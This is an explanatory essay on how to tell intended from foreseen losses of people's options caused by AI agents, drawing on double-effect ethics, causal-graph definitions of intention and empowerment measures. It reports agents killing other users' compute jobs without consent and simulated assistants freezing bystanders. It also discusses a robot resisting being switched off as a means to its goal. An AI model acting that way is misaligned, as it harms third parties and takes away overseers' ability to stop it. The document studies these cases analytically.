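# Intended and foreseen reductions of human options by AI agents

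## What it means to reduce someone's options as a means or as a side effect

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of one user. Its actions often change what other people can do. A person's *options* are the outcomes they could bring about if they chose to. A *reduction* of options, or a loss for short, is a fall in the number, range or reliability of those outcomes compared with a stated *baseline*, such as the agent doing nothing.

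An *intended reduction* is a loss of people's options that the agent's plan aims at, either for its own sake or as a step toward something else. A *foreseen reduction* is a loss that the agent expects from its plan but that does not help the plan succeed. Two plans can take the same options from the same people, with the loss intended in one and only foreseen in the other. Moral philosophers have long argued over how much that difference matters.

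The question now matters in practice because people send agents into shared systems to act for them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user in a group an agent and made the agents share a resource. In one setting, the agents filled a single food order under a spending cap, or made a single lodging booking whose payment shares had to add up to the listed price, so one user's request changed what the others could have. In another, researchers' agents shared one overnight budget for running AI jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to an AI judge, while agents built on Claude Opus 5 never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The counts show how often one agent cut into another user's work,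 but not whether the agent used that user's loss as a means or caused it as a side effect.

### The doctrine of double effect

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the doctrine of double effect, the principle that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible where causing the same harm as an end or a means would not be. The usual starting point is Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologica*, where he rejects Augustine's view that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas argues that a single act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one. The defender's blow saves his own life and kills the attacker. The act is lawful if he aims at saving himself and uses no more force than he needs.

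How much of the later doctrine Aquinas held depends on what he meant by "intend". If the word applies only to a person's final goal, Aquinas let the defender kill as a means of survival and ruled out only killing for its own sake. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), replied that Aquinas also allows a soldier or an officer of the law to intend a killing for the sake of the common good. That is killing as a means, and Aquinas uses "intend" for it, so the word must cover means as well as ends. This seems the better reading, though Černý reports that interpreters have continued to dispute the Latin phrases. Either way, the modern doctrine uses the wider sense, as does the definition of an intended reduction above.

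For centuries theologians applied the idea case by case. Mangan credits the first general treatment to Domingo de Santa Teresa, who wrote in 1647 as one of the Salmanticenses, a group of theologians at Salamanca, and the first fully modern one to a textbook that the Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury published in 1850. In Mangan's own statement, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

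1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.

The fourth condition is important because a harm does not become permissible just because the agent foresaw it without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes thinking otherwise as a common mistake. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain. Gury required a more serious reason the closer the cause is to the bad effect and the more probable that effect is. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that agents should accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to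 keep the foreseen harm small.

Harmful means are sometimes permissible, as when surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine of double effect absolutely prohibit causing grave harms, such as the death of an innocent person, as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a secular version, in which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means. The secular version is a better fit for everyday losses of options, where an absolute ban would be hard to defend.

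Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, restate the doctrine's conditions for an autonomous agent. Their proportionality condition requires the action's net utility to exceed a fixed positive amount. They stress that two actions whose consequences add up to the same total can get different verdicts, because the doctrine also counts the agent's intentions.

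### Two bombers

The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots from Michael Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987); the passage is available in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children there and terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the children in the school next to it will die, and he has worried about this a good deal, but he has concluded that depriving the enemy of the plant outweighs their deaths. Both raids kill the children and weaken the enemy equally. Under the doctrine of double effect, Strategic Bomber's raid might be permissible and Terror Bomber's not.

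Jonathan Bennett used nearly the same pair in his 1980 Tanner Lectures to work out what "intend" has to mean here. It must be weaker than "pursue for its own sake", because neither pilot wants dead civilians for their own sake, but stronger than "foresee", because both pilots foresee the deaths. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Bennett argues that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. The belief that civilians will die helps to explain why the terror bomber flies his mission. The other pilot, whom Bennett calls the tactical bomber, has the same belief, but it doesn't help to explain why he flies his.

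An *end* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. A *means* is something the agent brings about because of what it will lead to. A *side effect* is a result of the action that contributes nothing to the end. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on criminal law, gives a test for telling intended effects from side effects. If an intended effect doesn't occur, the action has at least partly failed, whereas a foreseen side effect can occur or not without affecting the action's success. *Foresight* is expectation, and an agent normally foresees its means and ends as well as its side effects.

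An *accident* is an effect that the agent neither aimed at nor expected. Aquinas discusses accidents right after self-defence. He argues that killing by chance is not in itself a sin, but that a man is still guilty if he was doing something unlawful or took too little care. Similarly, a software agent that blocks a room because it never checked who else needed it has caused a loss it did not foresee, and the failure to check is itself a fault.

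Bennett also proposed asking each pilot whether believing that no civilians would die would have made them less likely to go ahead. The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no. But the answers depend on what else changes along with that belief.

- If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will break enemy morale, so he goes ahead, and so does the tactical bomber.
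- If everything changes that the new belief would imply, the tactical bomber reasons backwards. He thinks the factory cannot be destroyed without killing civilians, so no deaths would mean no destroyed factory, and both men call off their raids.
- If only the *results* of the deaths change, the two come apart. Without deaths morale holds, and the terror raid is pointless. The factory is still destroyed, and the tactical raid goes ahead.

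Only the last version works, and it requires knowing which events cause which. The distinction it draws is clear enough, though Bennett himself could not see why so fine a difference should matter morally.

### Losing options without being worse off

Death is a harm on almost any account, but it is less clear whether a loss of options is. On the counterfactual account of harm in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Suppose an office has eight bookable slots in its one meeting room, and an agent reserves six of them. A colleague wants one of the two slots still free, so she books it and her meeting goes as planned. She is no worse off, so on this account the agent has not harmed her. Yet the agent reduced her choice from eight slots to two. That will matter to her if a client asks to move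 the meeting. It may also matter if somebody wants to pressure her, since a person with two alternatives is easier to steer than a person with eight.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of two people in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The one with the key can reach more of the world, even if she never uses it. They measure this as *empowerment*, the amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions carry about what happens next. They trained simulated assistants to help one user on small grids of walls and movable boxes while a bystander pursued its own goals, without including the bystander's interests in the training. The trained assistants left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly moving assistant did in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how it helped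 the user.

The cases behind those percentages may differ in whether the bystander's loss was useful to the assistant. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would have done nothing for the user. The bystander's loss was not useful to anyone. In another condition the assistant could freeze the bystander for three time steps, and it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant, working from a guess at the user's goal, treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to get rid of it. They present all of this as unintentional harm, and nobody did design it in. But if their explanation is right, the frozen bystander's loss was useful to the assistant, which makes it a means in the sense used here. The percentages come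 from five-by-five grids and should not be applied to offices, but it is more plausible that offices would also have a mixture of these two kinds of case.

### Two booking agents

Yang and colleagues also describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The running example simplifies this case to two identical offices, each with eight shared room slots. In each office, an agent working for a manager reserves six slots and leaves two for the manager's colleagues.

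Agent A's manager wants a team meeting at a time that the colleagues would rather avoid. Agent A reserves the six slots to leave the colleagues with few choices, so that they will accept the manager's time. Agent B's manager has six interviews to host, and each needs a room.

Each agent gains 10 for succeeding and loses 1 for making the bookings, for a total of 9. An agent that books nothing scores 0. Compared with booking nothing, the bookings take away six of the colleagues' eight slots in both offices. Someone who inspected only the two room calendars would find no difference between them.

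The two agents would respond differently if the building opened two more slots. Agent A's colleagues would then have four to choose from and might turn down the manager's time, so Agent A would have a reason to reserve the new slots too. Agent B already has its six rooms and would have no use for more. This point comes from Bennett's lectures, in which a terror bomber who sees that you have survived the raid has reason to drop another bomb on you, whereas a tactical bomber may be pleased for you.

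However, an agent can treat a loss as a sign of success even when the loss contributes nothing to that success, which can mislead anyone watching the agent. The tactical bomber would also take a report of many civilian deaths as good news, because it would be evidence that he had hit the factory. Likewise, Agent B can infer from a report that the colleagues are down to two slots that its bookings went through.

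### Drawing the two plans as graphs

The agents differ in where the loss falls in a chain of causes, and a *causal influence model* can represent that chain. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed these models in *Agent Incentives* by combining two older tools, diagrams for analysing decisions and mathematical models of cause and effect. The model starts from a graph in which each node is something that can vary and each arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Squares usually represent the agent's decisions, circles represent chance events or other features of the world, and diamonds represent the agent's utility, the score it tries to maximise.

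The arrows don't specify how much one thing affects another, so every node except the decision also has a function that determines its value from the nodes that point to it and any background randomness. The decision gets its function when the agent picks a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what it observes. We can then calculate what will happen. We can also set one node's value by hand and recalculate only the nodes downstream of it, which is the kind of change Bennett's question required.

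Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. It also affects the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks by the direct route and would prefer that it not manipulate opinions to get them. Drawing these effects as a graph makes the unwanted route easy to identify.

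The booking agents' graphs are smaller still:

- **Agent A:** booking → slots left to colleagues → colleagues accept the time → utility
- **Agent B:** booking → interviews hosted → utility, with a separate branch, booking → slots left to colleagues, that goes no further

Both graphs also have an arrow straight from booking to utility, for the cost. The functions are as follows.

| Node | Agent A | Agent B |
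| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking (square) | Reserve six slots or none | Reserve six slots or none |
| Slots left to colleagues (circle) | 8 minus the number reserved | 8 minus the number reserved |
| Success (circle) | Colleagues accept if two slots or fewer are left | Manager hosts the interviews if the agent holds six slots |
| Utility (diamond) | 10 for success, minus 1 for booking | 10 for success, minus 1 for booking |

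To apply Bennett's question to each agent, we keep the bookings in place but set "slots left to colleagues" to eight, as if the colleagues had lost nothing. In Agent A's graph, the colleagues then no longer accept the manager's time, so booking yields −1. Doing nothing yields 0, so Agent A would not have booked. In Agent B's graph, no arrow leads out of the overwritten node, so the interviews go ahead and booking still yields 9.

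*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two graph shapes as the basis for a formal definition of intention. In the side-effect graph, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. The graph has an arrow from the fire to the car but none from the car to Bob's utility. In the example of means, a robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished, all as steps toward getting the coffee. Removing people's option to switch the robot off is therefore a means to its goal.

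Ward and colleagues also note that such a graph can represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be, and that intention normally depends on the agent's beliefs. In an old example they borrow, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

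Agents A and B are easy to tell apart because the example includes their graphs. Real agents come without graphs, which leaves three practical questions. Can the difference between the two kinds of loss be defined precisely enough to cover less tidy cases? Can developers train an agent so that it has nothing to gain when other people lose options? And after a loss, can an investigator tell which kind it was?

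## Defining when a loss of options is intended

No formal definition of intention has become standard. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists a consensus definition as an open problem and cites Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multiagent systems, in which they called the attempt "the road to hell". Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition is at least precise enough to calculate with, and others have begun to use it. For example, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses it to distinguish deception from misleading someone by accident.

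The core of the definition is a *fixed-outcome test*. We suppose that an outcome is guaranteed by other means and ask whether the agent would still have reason to act as it did. If not, the agent intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who waters her plants, which makes them grow. She would stop watering them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

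Bennett asked whether the bombers would still act if no harm would result. Under the fixed-outcome test, the question is whether the agent would still act if the harm were going to happen anyway. The two questions usually get matching answers, but the answers can differ when an agent has more than one reason to act.

### One outcome, several reasons, particular settings

Ward and colleagues build the definition in three steps. In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

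To apply this to the booking agents, we fix the node "slots left to colleagues" at two, whatever the agent does, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

- **Agent A**, if it books nothing, now gets 10. The colleagues have two slots, so they accept the manager's time, and there is no booking to pay for. Booking yields only 9. Agent A no longer has a reason to book, so it intended the loss.
- **Agent B**, if it books nothing, gets 0, because it has no rooms and the interviews don't happen. Booking still yields 9. Agent B has as much reason to book as before, so it only foresaw the loss.

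If we guarantee the colleagues' agreement instead of their two slots, Agent A again gets 10 for doing nothing. It therefore intended both the agreement, which was its end, and the loss, which was its means. The definition covers both without a separate rule for means.

The simple version fails when no single outcome is reason enough to act. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she could have only one of the three. She would still give if any one of them were guaranteed, so the simple version counts none of them as intended. The second version counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that pass the test together, and no smaller part of the set would pass. Alice also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the set passes without that outcome, so it is a side effect.

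The manager of a third booking agent, Agent C, has six interviews to host and also wants the colleagues to accept an unpopular meeting time. Each success is worth 10 and booking subtracts 1, so booking yields 19. If we hold the colleagues at two slots or guarantee the interviews, but not both, doing nothing yields only 10. If we guarantee both, doing nothing yields 20, which beats 19. Agent C therefore intended the colleagues' loss as one of two joint reasons for booking. Under Bennett's question, the loss would not count as intended, because Agent C would still book for the sake of the interviews without it. The fixed-outcome verdict seems better, because if the building opened two more slots, Agent C would have a reason to take them that Agent B lacks.

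The third version deals with chance. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy wanted that result but did not cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore define intention relative to a *setting*, a full specification of everything that chance decides, and they also require the set of settings to be as small as possible.

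Suppose that on one day in five a burst pipe closes the same six rooms that Agent A would reserve. Agent A cannot tell in advance which days these are, and the booking system accepts its reservations regardless. Booking yields 9 every day. Doing nothing yields 10 on flooded days and 0 on dry ones, an average of 2. If we hold the colleagues at two slots on dry days only, doing nothing yields 10 every day. Holding them there on flooded days as well would add nothing, because the pipe has already limited them to two slots. Agent A therefore intended the loss on dry days only.

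The full definition puts these steps together. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ an alternative it could have followed. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which we hold them fixed. The agent intentionally caused an outcome in a setting if both belong to some Y and W for which

*expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y held in W at the values π would have produced*

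and from which nothing can be removed without making the inequality false. The expected utilities come from the agent's own model of the world, which makes this a *subjective* definition. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version for agents whose models nobody can inspect.

They prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Halpern's term is slightly broader than "the outcome would not have happened otherwise". For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, but Suzy's throw is an actual cause because it makes the difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy never threw. The theorem implies that no agent intentionally causes something it believes it cannot influence.

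### What the graph can settle without numbers

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has a path of arrows from the decision, through that outcome, to the agent's utility. Agent B's graph has no arrow leading out of "slots left to colleagues", so that loss cannot be intended, whatever numbers are used. An inspector who trusts the graph can therefore rule out intent without calculating anything.

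Conversely, for any graph with such a path, some functions and probabilities make the outcome intended, but those in the case at hand may not, so the calculation is still needed.

The same path is the criterion for an *instrumental control incentive*, which Everitt and colleagues had defined three years earlier. They ask whether the choice would matter to an agent if it could choose its decision's effect on one variable separately from the decision's other effects. Formally, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, expected utility changes when the variable is set to the value some decision would have given it and everything else stays the same. Bennett's question required setting the colleagues' slots back to eight while keeping the bookings. This lowered Agent A's utility and left Agent B's unchanged, so only Agent A has the incentive.

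An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable in turn affects its utility. Agent A would benefit from controlling the number of rooms in the building, but booking doesn't change that number, so Agent A has no instrumental control incentive on it.

An incentive on a variable shows that the agent has a stake in its value, but not whether the agent wants it higher or lower, so it doesn't establish an intention to reduce it. Suppose Agent B's colleagues complain when they have only two slots, and the complaints lower its manager's payoff by 2. Booking now yields 7, and there is a path from booking through the slots to utility. If the colleagues had eight slots while the bookings stood, Agent B would get 9, so it has an instrumental control incentive on their slots. But if we hold the colleagues at two slots and Agent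 B books nothing, it gets −2, far worse than the 7 it gets by booking, so it did not intend the loss. Its incentive is to leave the colleagues more slots if it can.

The two concepts also differ in that the incentive is a property of the decision problem, because it has to hold for every optimal policy, while an intention is a property of the policy an agent actually follows. Path-specific objectives are based on the idea that a designer who removes the path removes both the incentive and the intention.

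### The definition it repaired

The inequality and the smallest-set condition come from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They first define when an agent intends to *affect* a variable, using a test much like the one above. Such an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of that variable if the value is possible and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

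The second stage handles cases like that of a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung, knowing that the operation may kill the patient. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. The second stage excludes the death because it requires an intended result to have the best possible value, which here is survival.

The 2018 definition also gives wrong results in other cases. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that shows addictive content to keep a user watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest score, although it has no influence on whether the user sleeps. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, because that is the best outcome, but not the viewing that its addictive content produces. Fixing outcomes separately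 for each setting reverses both results. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, also finds the best-outcome requirement extreme, since an agent may aim for an outcome that is merely good enough.

Ward and colleagues kept another feature of the 2018 definition, the *reference set*, the list of alternatives we compare the agent's choice with. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of a rescue, so he saves George for a total of 9 rather than the other two for 8.5. He intended to save George if we compare this choice only with doing nothing. If we add the morally better rescue of Tom and Jim to the list, he also intended to protect his shoes.

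The choice of reference set also matters for Agent B. Suppose it could have hosted the interviews in a hotel at a cost of 3, leaving all eight slots to the colleagues. If the reference set includes the hotel, Agent B intended to avoid the hotel bill, because using the hotel would yield 10 if it were free, compared with 9 for what Agent B did. The colleagues' loss is still a side effect, but the analysis now includes what Agent B gained by not sparing them. Anyone judging an agent should therefore compare its action with the considerate alternatives it passed over as well as with inaction.

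### Bratman's roles and Duff's test

Philosophers have also defined intention by its role in an agent's thinking. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises this tradition, from Bratman to the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, who defined intention as choice with commitment. Bratman gave intentions three roles. They require the agent to work out how to achieve what it intends. They rule out conflicting intentions, so someone who intends to fly from London to Los Angeles tomorrow cannot also intend to fly to Shenzhen. And they lead the agent to track its progress and adjust if the attempt is failing.

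A merely foreseen effect has none of these roles. Agent A has to work out how many slots it must take to leave the colleagues short, reject any plan that would hand slots back, and watch for new slots. Agent B doesn't need to do any of this. Bratman's account is less exact than the inequality, but it covers how a plan unfolds over time and suggests several different things to look for in an agent's reasoning. The account is harder to apply to an agent that doesn't plan.

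According to the legal philosopher Antony Duff, an agent intends a result if the agent wants it, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. His *test of failure* resembles the earlier one from criminal law, but failure depends on the agent's own view at the time of acting. The test classifies Agents A and B as expected. Agent C's plan would only half fail if the colleagues kept all their choices, and the test does not specify whether a partial failure is enough to make the loss of options intended.

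All of these accounts seem to need an agent with beliefs about what its actions lead to, which agents trained by *model-free* reinforcement learning don't have in any obvious sense. This method trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding good results, and produces a policy that links situations directly to actions without predicting consequences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such an agent can still have intentions. In their view, the reward gives it something like a desire. Training makes an action more likely because the action tended to produce the reward, and they treat this as something like acting on a belief. They add that people can act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating at the time, and that Duff's three conditions don't require planning.

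A model-free version of Agent A might learn over thousands of simulated weeks to reserve six slots, because the weeks in which it did so ended with the colleagues agreeing. It may represent nothing about the colleagues, yet their loss of choice explains why it learned the habit. Ashton and Franklin concede that calling this a belief may be a stretch, and conclude that such agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. That seems right. The graph to analyse for such an agent is therefore that of its training environment, and if nobody kept a record of that environment, the question of whether the agent intended the loss may have no answer. The agent cannot provide one, because it has no model with which to explain its own actions.

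### The problem of closeness

A defender of Agent A could say that it aimed at full rooms, which harm nobody in themselves, and that the colleagues' lack of choice was only a side effect. This is a better defence than saying that Agent A aimed only at the colleagues' agreement, because the loss of options was the means to that agreement and so counts as intended under the fixed-outcome test.

Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad effect closely attached. Bennett's example is a terror bomber who wants to break enemy morale. The bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would still succeed. He can therefore claim that he merely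 foresaw their deaths, and the doctrine of double effect, which was supposed to condemn him, seems to excuse him. According to an objection that FitzPatrick (2006) reports in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, the distinction between intended and foreseen harm is so arbitrary that anyone who can use it to excuse some harmful acts can use it to excuse any.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a short reply, while conceding that it will not cover more sophisticated cases. The bomber's chosen way of making the civilians seem dead is to kill them, so he intends their deaths as a means. But *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only defence against a lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would accept that the defender can aim only to incapacitate the attacker and merely foresee the death.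 If the bomber kills in order to make people seem dead, the defender may equally be killing in order to incapacitate, and so intending the death.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids the difficulty by changing what the doctrine prohibits. His version counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. Such a choice is objectionable because the agent presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. The bomber plainly intends to do something to the civilians, so the doctrine counts against his choice however he describes their deaths.

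FitzPatrick instead tries to say when two effects are too close to separate. He distinguishes causing a harm from constituting it. If the thing an agent intends *causes* a harm, the agent may have only foreseen the harm, but if it *constitutes* the harm, as blowing a person to pieces constitutes killing them, the agent cannot intend one without the other.

The case of the booking agents favours Quinn's account. Agent A intends to affect the colleagues, because its plan works by changing what they will agree to, whereas Agent B's plan doesn't involve them. FitzPatrick's appeal to constitution is less promising here. Both agents intend to hold six of the building's eight slots, and holding six arguably just is leaving the colleagues with two, so on this view Agent B would intend the loss too. A defender of FitzPatrick could reply that the loss depends on the further fact that the building has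 only eight slots, but the same reply applies to Agent A. The problem is likely to recur wherever people share something scarce, since one person's having it amounts to another's going without.

In many formal logics of intention, an agent that intends one thing also intends everything it knows to be equivalent to it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that this rule is too strong because it counts foreseen side effects as intended.

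### The verdict depends on the variables

The formal definition still faces the problem of closeness, because what counts as intended depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of side track, where it will stop only because it hits a man. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. That person does intend to kill him if the model has only a variable for his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the model with only that variable for someone who cannot imagine the man being hit without dying.

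The same thing happens to Agent A. Each row below is a different drawing of its plan. In each row, we hold "slots left" at two and compare booking, which always yields 9, with not booking.

| Drawing of Agent A's plan | Side branch | Not booking yields | Verdict on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booking → slots left → agreement | None | 10 | Intended |
| Booking → rooms full → agreement | Rooms full → slots left | 0 | Foreseen |
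| Booking → slots left → calendar looks full → agreement | None | 10 | Intended |
| Booking → calendar looks full → agreement | Booking → slots left | 0 | Foreseen |

However, the drawings make different predictions, so the modeller cannot simply choose the one that gives the preferred verdict. According to the second row, the colleagues would agree whenever the six rooms were full, even if they had eight other slots to use. We could test this by opening six more slots. If the colleagues then turned the manager down, the drawing would be missing an arrow from "slots left" to "agreement", and Agent A would lose its excuse. The last row applies Bennett's challenge to an office where the calendar only has to look full. That row would be accurate if the calendar's appearance did not depend on which rooms were really free. In an ordinary booking system it does, so the third row is the right one.

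An experiment can therefore settle many disputes over variables, but not a dispute between two descriptions that are true in exactly the same cases, such as "six slots taken" and "two slots left" in a building that will always have eight.

Leaving out a variable can also make the definition classify an intended outcome as unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, and the effort of studying at -1. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make her stop studying, because the job follows from them. Guaranteeing only the job is not enough, and a set containing both is larger than necessary. The definition thus implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, which is absurd. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring fixes this, because accomplishment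 and the job together then form a smallest set.

Ward et al. use the same smallest-set condition, so their definition has the same gap and can miss Agent C. If the modeller omits "interviews hosted" and attaches the reward directly to "rooms held", guaranteeing the rooms is enough by itself, and the definition treats the colleagues' loss as a side effect. To avoid this, a modeller should give each source of reward its own node, separate from whatever produces it.

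### Effects that are virtually certain

Criminal law often avoids the problem of closeness by not requiring that the defendant aimed at the harm. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, distinguishes *direct intent*, which covers ends and the means to them, from *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the person knew were almost certain. His main example comes from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Ashton shows that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not count the deaths as intended, though the man can still be guilty of murder under English law.

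The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Where killing was not the defendant's purpose, the jury may find that he intended it only if they are sure that his actions were virtually certain to cause death or serious injury, and that he realised this. An Oxford University Press problem for law students shows how strict this test is. Bob sets fire to Peter's house to frighten him, and Peter dies. Bob probably did not intend to kill, since death was neither his aim nor virtually certain. A person who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk is *reckless*, which the law usually treats as less serious than intention.

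The wording has to allow for plans that are unlikely to work. If the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the deaths are improbable, but they are certain if the bomber gets what he wants. Ashton's formal version therefore counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either overall or given that the plan succeeds. Unlike the fixed-outcome test, this calculation needs no utility function once it is clear that the agent intended something else, which helps when nobody knows exactly what the agent values.

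Agent B's bookings are certain to take six slots from the colleagues, so Agent B obliquely intended the loss, whatever probability threshold is used. Agent A intended it directly. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes between the two agents, but a rule that accepts either kind of intent would treat them alike.

Ashton proposes twelve requirements for a definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. One is that a result need only be foreseeable, not likely, so an assassin who takes a shot that will probably miss still intends to kill. Others are that an agent who intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it, that intent depends on the agent's own beliefs about causes, and that a failed attempt can still be intentional. Ward and colleagues consider seven of the twelve and design their definition to meet all but one of these. They deliberately leave out the requirement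 that side effects can be obliquely intended, because they want to capture only direct intent.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is much wider than theirs. An agent directly intends a result if it aimed at that result, or if it could have done something else that it expected to be less likely to cause it. He defends the second condition as a description of what courts do when they cannot know what a defendant was thinking. If someone knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head, for example, it is hard to believe that they meant no harm. But Agent B could have booked nothing, so under this condition the loss it caused would be directly intended too. So would every other foreseen loss that an agent could have made less likely, which would leave the doctrine of double effect with nothing to distinguish.

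Even oblique intent needs an exception for people who are trying to prevent the harm. Suppose a father throws his child from a burning house because the fire would otherwise kill the child, though he knows the fall will cause serious injury. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued that someone whose purpose is to avoid a result should not count as obliquely intending it.

The narrow and wide definitions are useful for different decisions. A building manager deciding whether two more slots would help the colleagues needs the narrow definition to predict whether the agent would take those too. The wide definition is needed to decide whether Agent B's owner can excuse the loss because nobody aimed at it.

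## Measuring the loss and sorting its causes

How large a loss is and whether an agent intended it are separate questions. In the running example, we can partly judge the size of the loss without a formula. The two remaining slots were among the original eight, so the colleagues can do nothing now that they could not do before. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses this kind of comparison to define power. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if it lets them bring about every future that the other does. Equivalently, they can do at least as well in it, whatever they want.

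This comparison requires no assumptions about what people want, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as Oberman's example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel. Ranking these two requires a numerical measure, which has to weigh some options against others. Oberman points out that measures that never fall when someone gains options can disagree only about the pairs this comparison leaves unranked. The bookings therefore cannot raise the colleagues' score on any such measure, though the measures differ in how much the colleagues lose.

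### States, influence and goals

The simplest measure counts the states a person can still reach. But a state can stay reachable while somebody else decides whether the person gets there. Suppose an agent took over all eight slots and assigned the colleagues a different one each day. They would still end up in every slot eventually, but never by choice. Measures based on reachability would show no change, and Yang and colleagues object to them for this reason.

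Empowerment avoids the problem because it depends on the person's own actions. It is the mutual information I(A; S) between those actions, A, and the state that follows, S. A colleague who can get any of eight slots by asking for it has up to 3 bits of empowerment, and one who can get either of two slots has up to 1 bit.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes *potential empowerment*, the most influence a person's actions could have, from *effective empowerment*, the influence they have when the person behaves in a particular way. Someone who always books the ten o'clock slot has an effective empowerment of zero however many slots are free, because her choice never varies and so carries no information. Effective empowerment can therefore fall because a person's habits have changed, and it can stay the same even when she has lost options.

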